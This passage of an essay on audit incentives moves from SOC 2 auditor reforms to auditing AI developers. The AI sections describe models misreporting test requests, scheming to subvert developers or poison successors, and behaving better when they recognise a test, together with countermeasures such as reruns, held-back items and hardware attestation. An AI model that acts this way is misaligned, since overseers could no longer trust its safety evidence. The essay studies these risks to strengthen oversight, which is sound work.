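Repeat audits are a weaker deterrent for a generally honest firm that does one favour a year for a valued client. The firm has a 4% chance of exposure, so the penalty still has to exceed $137,500, about 17 times the fee, to deter it. A penalty that large would do serious harm if imposed by mistake. An honest firm with 200 clients would face about ten repeat audits a year, and if 5% of these wrongly found against it, it would be falsely accused once every two years on average. One bad result should therefore lead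 to more repeat audits before anyone takes away the firm's licence.

### Choosing among the reforms

If a repeat audit costs $12,000 because the second auditor has to learn the system from scratch, repeating 5% of audits adds $600 to the average cost of a report. The costs of the other reforms are harder to estimate.

| Reform | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Auditors spend more time learning unfamiliar systems | Companies cannot choose a specialist, and somebody needs the power to enforce the draw |
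| Pooled fees | A levy, and a body to collect and distribute it | A flat fee pays too much for simple companies and too little for complex ones |
| Repeat audits of a sample | About $600 per report in the example | The evidence may have gone before the second auditor arrives |
| Published inspection results | Low, since reviews already take place | Firms may be less open with reviewers, and customers may not read the results |
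| Liability to users of the report | Higher insurance premiums and fees | Customers must prove that the report caused their loss, usually years later |

Publishing audit firms' review results is the easiest first step. Secureframe, which sells a compliance platform, identified 261 SOC 2 audit firms and found that 193 of them (74%) had a publicly visible clean pass. Since most firms have one, customers can learn more from a missing pass than from a visible one. The AICPA is also exploring a SOC Quality Center, which would serve as a kind of badge for participating firms. If most good firms joined, a missing badge would be informative in much the same way. But a pass offers customers little protection as long as the review behind it may cover only a handful of files.

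Liability has the advantage that the people harmed would enforce it, but courts have long worried about exposing auditors to claims from everyone who reads a report. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, though it left open a claim for fraud. States now differ on whether to allow such negligence claims. A small firm that signs hundreds of cheap reports may also be unable to pay damages. Compulsory insurance would partly solve that and would give insurers a reason to inspect the firms they cover.

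Assigning auditors at random and paying them from pooled fees would do the most to remove the conflict of interest, but these measures suit a market with a regulator that can impose them. SOC 2 has no such regulator, and companies could fairly object to being randomly assigned an auditor who has never seen their kind of system.

Applying the Gujarat design only to the second auditor would be easier. Companies would keep choosing their own auditors, and a small levy on every report would pay for randomly assigned repeat audits of 5% of them. The second auditor would be independent of the company, the platform and the first auditor. State boards could make this a condition of a licence. Large customers could start sooner by contractually requiring suppliers to pay the levy and, if randomly selected, open their systems to a second auditor.

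## Audits of AI developers

A company that builds language models can use them to produce evidence about those same models. For example, a developer that wants to show that a new model refuses dangerous requests could have a model write the test software, send 20,000 requests, grade the answers and draft the safety report chapter that presents the results. An auditor who relies on that chapter is a little like one who relies on an access review written by the contractor whose access is being reviewed.

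### When the model helps write its own file

The most ordinary danger is a bug in the test software. If the software counts a timed-out request as a refusal, the model will look safer than it is, even though nobody has lied. If an AI agent runs the test, it may also report requests it never sent, as agents do in other kinds of work.

The model could also have a stake in the result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, uses "scheming" to mean AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals (*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor. If such a model helped run its own safety test, it would be more likely to get a good result, so a good result would be weaker evidence of safety.

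Even a complete and genuine test log can be misleading, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI that showed this effect.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

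### What developers must document, and who reads it

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

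On 3 December, the White House published dates for the companies' voluntary pledges. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

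An auditor needs criteria to judge against, but may start a month before the minimum standards exist. The auditor could spend that month helping to make the standards testable, but would then be judging the company against criteria it had helped to write.

The EU AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation of training and testing. They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but no outside body has to approve the documentation before a model is released. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. A voluntary code of practice also calls for developers of the most capable models to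 use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May partly in response to this code.

High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, need a conformity assessment before they go on the market. For most of the uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses itself by checking its own quality system and documentation. Some biometric systems, and AI in products such as certain medical devices, need an assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

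OpenAI has also started to require more documentation of itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular way of deploying a system is safe enough. OpenAI's September paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. Under the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

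| Source of the demand | Who reads the documents | Must an outsider test the claims? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The auditor; a board committee reads the auditor's reports | An outsider should assess the controls, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no method |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | EU officials, on request | No, though officials may |
| EU self-assessment of high-risk systems | The provider, and regulators if they ask | No |
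| EU assessment by a notified body | The notified body | Yes, if the provider's own tests are inadequate |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Mainly OpenAI's own reviewers | No law requires it |

A developer's model could draft all of these documents. Only the accord and the notified-body procedure routinely call for an outsider to check the evidence behind them, and the accord lets the company choose that outsider.

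### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose grading audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements. At the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat and looks for evidence that would expose it.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor still has to assume | Estimated cost |
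|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system from outside for a few weeks or months, and reads some internal documents | That the company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Spends months on internal records and interviews, and reruns a sample of the company's tests | That the sample is representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
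| 3, high | Has full access to all models and may examine any decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Inspects facilities without warning and checks the hardware for tampering | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in the cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

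Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered level 1 already achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

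Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor has a fair chance of detecting a fabricated test result, but that chance depends on which evaluations the auditor reruns and how many. Suppose a safety case relies on 40 internal evaluations, two of which never took place. An auditor who reruns five at random has a 24% chance of picking at least one of the two. Rerunning 20 raises the chance to 76%. The auditor would do better to start with the evaluations that matter most to the safety argument.

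Level 1 and 2 audits suit a company that makes honest mistakes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that these audits are less likely to detect fraud, and that level 1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. A report on a level 1 or 2 audit should state the level prominently, because a reader who sees only "independently audited" will probably assume something closer to level 3.

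Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers and could gain from more demand for audits. Their view of how much auditing is needed therefore needs careful scrutiny. Their interest is less of a problem for the scale, which makes the weakness of the cheaper audits explicit.

### When the evidence expires

A provider can change a model soon after it is audited, whereas a financial audit covers a year that has already ended. Facchini (2026) measured how much this matters in *Auditing a Moving Target* by repeating a fairness audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Each model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied.

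Three of the four models tested in the study's first round, in September 2025, were no longer available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting service had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the kind of access the study used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name but showed a different pattern of bias. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. In a joint test of nine such effects, a change that large would arise by chance about once in 200 times, though no single effect was significant under the study's strictest test.

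The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, including those of newer models, so the general finding held even though the measurements did not. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave founders from these universities more money, while its newer model mainly funded them more often. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

Providers' stated minimum notice for retiring a generally available model ranged from nothing to six months, and none of their contracts guaranteed a stable model. Facchini could compare practice with policy in only two cases, OpenAI and Mistral, and both companies gave three months' notice instead of the stated six. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8 and announced this in a changelog. A customer who missed the changelog could have kept citing an audit of version 3.7 while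 using 3.8.

The study kept no record of which model answered its 2025 calls, so the model can be identified only from the saved program that made the request. It is also unclear from the outputs whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed how it ran. The figures come from one investment task, and refusals of dangerous requests might be more or less stable. Still, the result is a problem for rules such as New York City's, which allow a bias audit of a hiring tool to serve as evidence for up to a year.

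Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and conducting a new audit whenever the model changes. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when any of them changes. Both proposals seem right, but neither works if the developer alone decides which changes to report. An auditor can partly check for unreported changes by sending the model the same few hundred questions every week and investigating any shift in the answers.

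### Checking a claimed evaluation

Suppose the developer reports that its model complied with 3% of the 20,000 dangerous requests. The auditor can rerun a random 200 of them on a saved copy of the model, using test software that the model did not write. The auditor should see about six failures if the report is right, and about 20 if the true rate is 10%. An auditor who questions the report whenever there are more than ten failures will miss a true rate of 10% less than 1% of the time, and will question a correct report about 4% of the time.

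Rerunning the test will not help if the developer trained the model on it, since the model will do equally well again. The auditor needs new requests that the developer has never seen. If the model complies with 3% of the old requests and 12% of the new ones, it may have learned the test, or the new requests may just be harder to refuse. Giving both sets to a model that predates the test helps separate the two explanations.

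Held-back test items are hard to reuse. If the auditor sends them through the developer's ordinary service, the developer's logs will contain them, and the developer could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer cannot observe or influence the tests.

The auditor also needs to know which model produced the result. The test report can include a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so that anyone with a copy of the weights can check that they match. But the weights do not fully determine how the service behaves. Facchini notes that Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model in July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A hash of the weights would have stayed the same, so the auditor should also hash the filters, instructions and settings.

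Customers cannot hash a model they reach only over the internet. At level 2, auditors would compare the statistical pattern of the released model's answers with that of the audited copy's. This can reveal a crude substitution, but a model's answers also vary from run to run. In Facchini's study, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the model's name did not change. The auditor therefore has to establish first how much variation is normal.

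### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation could let the auditor verify a test without seeing the model, and without the developer seeing the questions. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A test might run like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program and record its hash.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the processor measures what it has loaded.
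3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test items. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the agreed results, such as the number of failures.
5. The processor signs a statement with a key whose certificate comes from the chip's manufacturer.

In simplified form, the statement is

attestation = Sign(chip's key, [H(program), H(model), H(test items), H(results), random number])

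The auditor supplies the random number, so the developer cannot present an old run as a new one. If the signature and hashes check out, the auditor knows that the stated program ran on the stated model and produced the reported results. A language model could not produce a valid attestation just by writing "all tests passed".

The developer could still run the test ten times and show only the best result. A borderline model with a 30% chance of passing a noisy test has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The auditor can prevent this by issuing one random number for each permitted run and treating any missing result as a failure.

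| What went wrong | Rerun | Held-back items | Hash of the weights | Attested run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invented the results | Exposed if the invented score is wrong | Exposed if the invented score is wrong | Not exposed | Exposed, because no valid attestation exists |
| The developer trained the model on the test | Not exposed | Usually exposed | Not exposed | Exposed only if the items are new |
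| The developer released a different model | Exposed only if the auditor tests the released one | Exposed only if the auditor tests the released one | Exposed if the auditor can inspect the released file | Exposed only if the released service is attested too |
| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | Not exposed | Sometimes exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

Published trials are at an early stage. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested its PySyft framework with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips that protected both sides' information. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems outside production, so the results show that the method can work but not that it is ready for a frontier model. A large model runs on many chips at once, and tests in which it browses the web or operates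 other software depend on events outside the enclave.

The developer may also own the machines, which gives it time and physical access to attack them. Level 4 audits would therefore include destructively examining some chips for tampering. Until that is practical, an attestation from hardware that a third party controls is better evidence than one from the developer's own data centre.

### Secrecy and security

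Developers have legitimate reasons to limit an auditor's access. A leaked copy of the weights would let a rival or a criminal run the model without its safeguards. Internal documents may reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry ideas between them, and export controls and privacy law may restrict who can see certain material.

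They reply that other industries already handle similar secrets. Companies preparing a merger let a separate "clean team" read confidential files in a controlled room. AI auditors could likewise work on site using monitored computers, divide sensitive material among themselves, and accept legal liability for leaks. These precautions address most of the objection to letting auditors read documents and run tests. They are less convincing for unrestricted copies of the weights, but auditors rarely need to take those off site.

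OpenAI has accepted some of this in its current pilot. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors and provides for a secure on-site environment. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to examine training, evaluations and internal use for attempts at subversion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

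This is deeper access than a test of the finished product allows, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the pilot may satisfy the White House accord, as OpenAI says it does, but that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

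Limits on access do the most harm when readers don't know about them. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, and every auditor hired under the accord should ask for the same right. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. For example, if a developer will not allow a rerun of its most important safety test, the auditor should report the result as unverified, however persuasive the safety case is.
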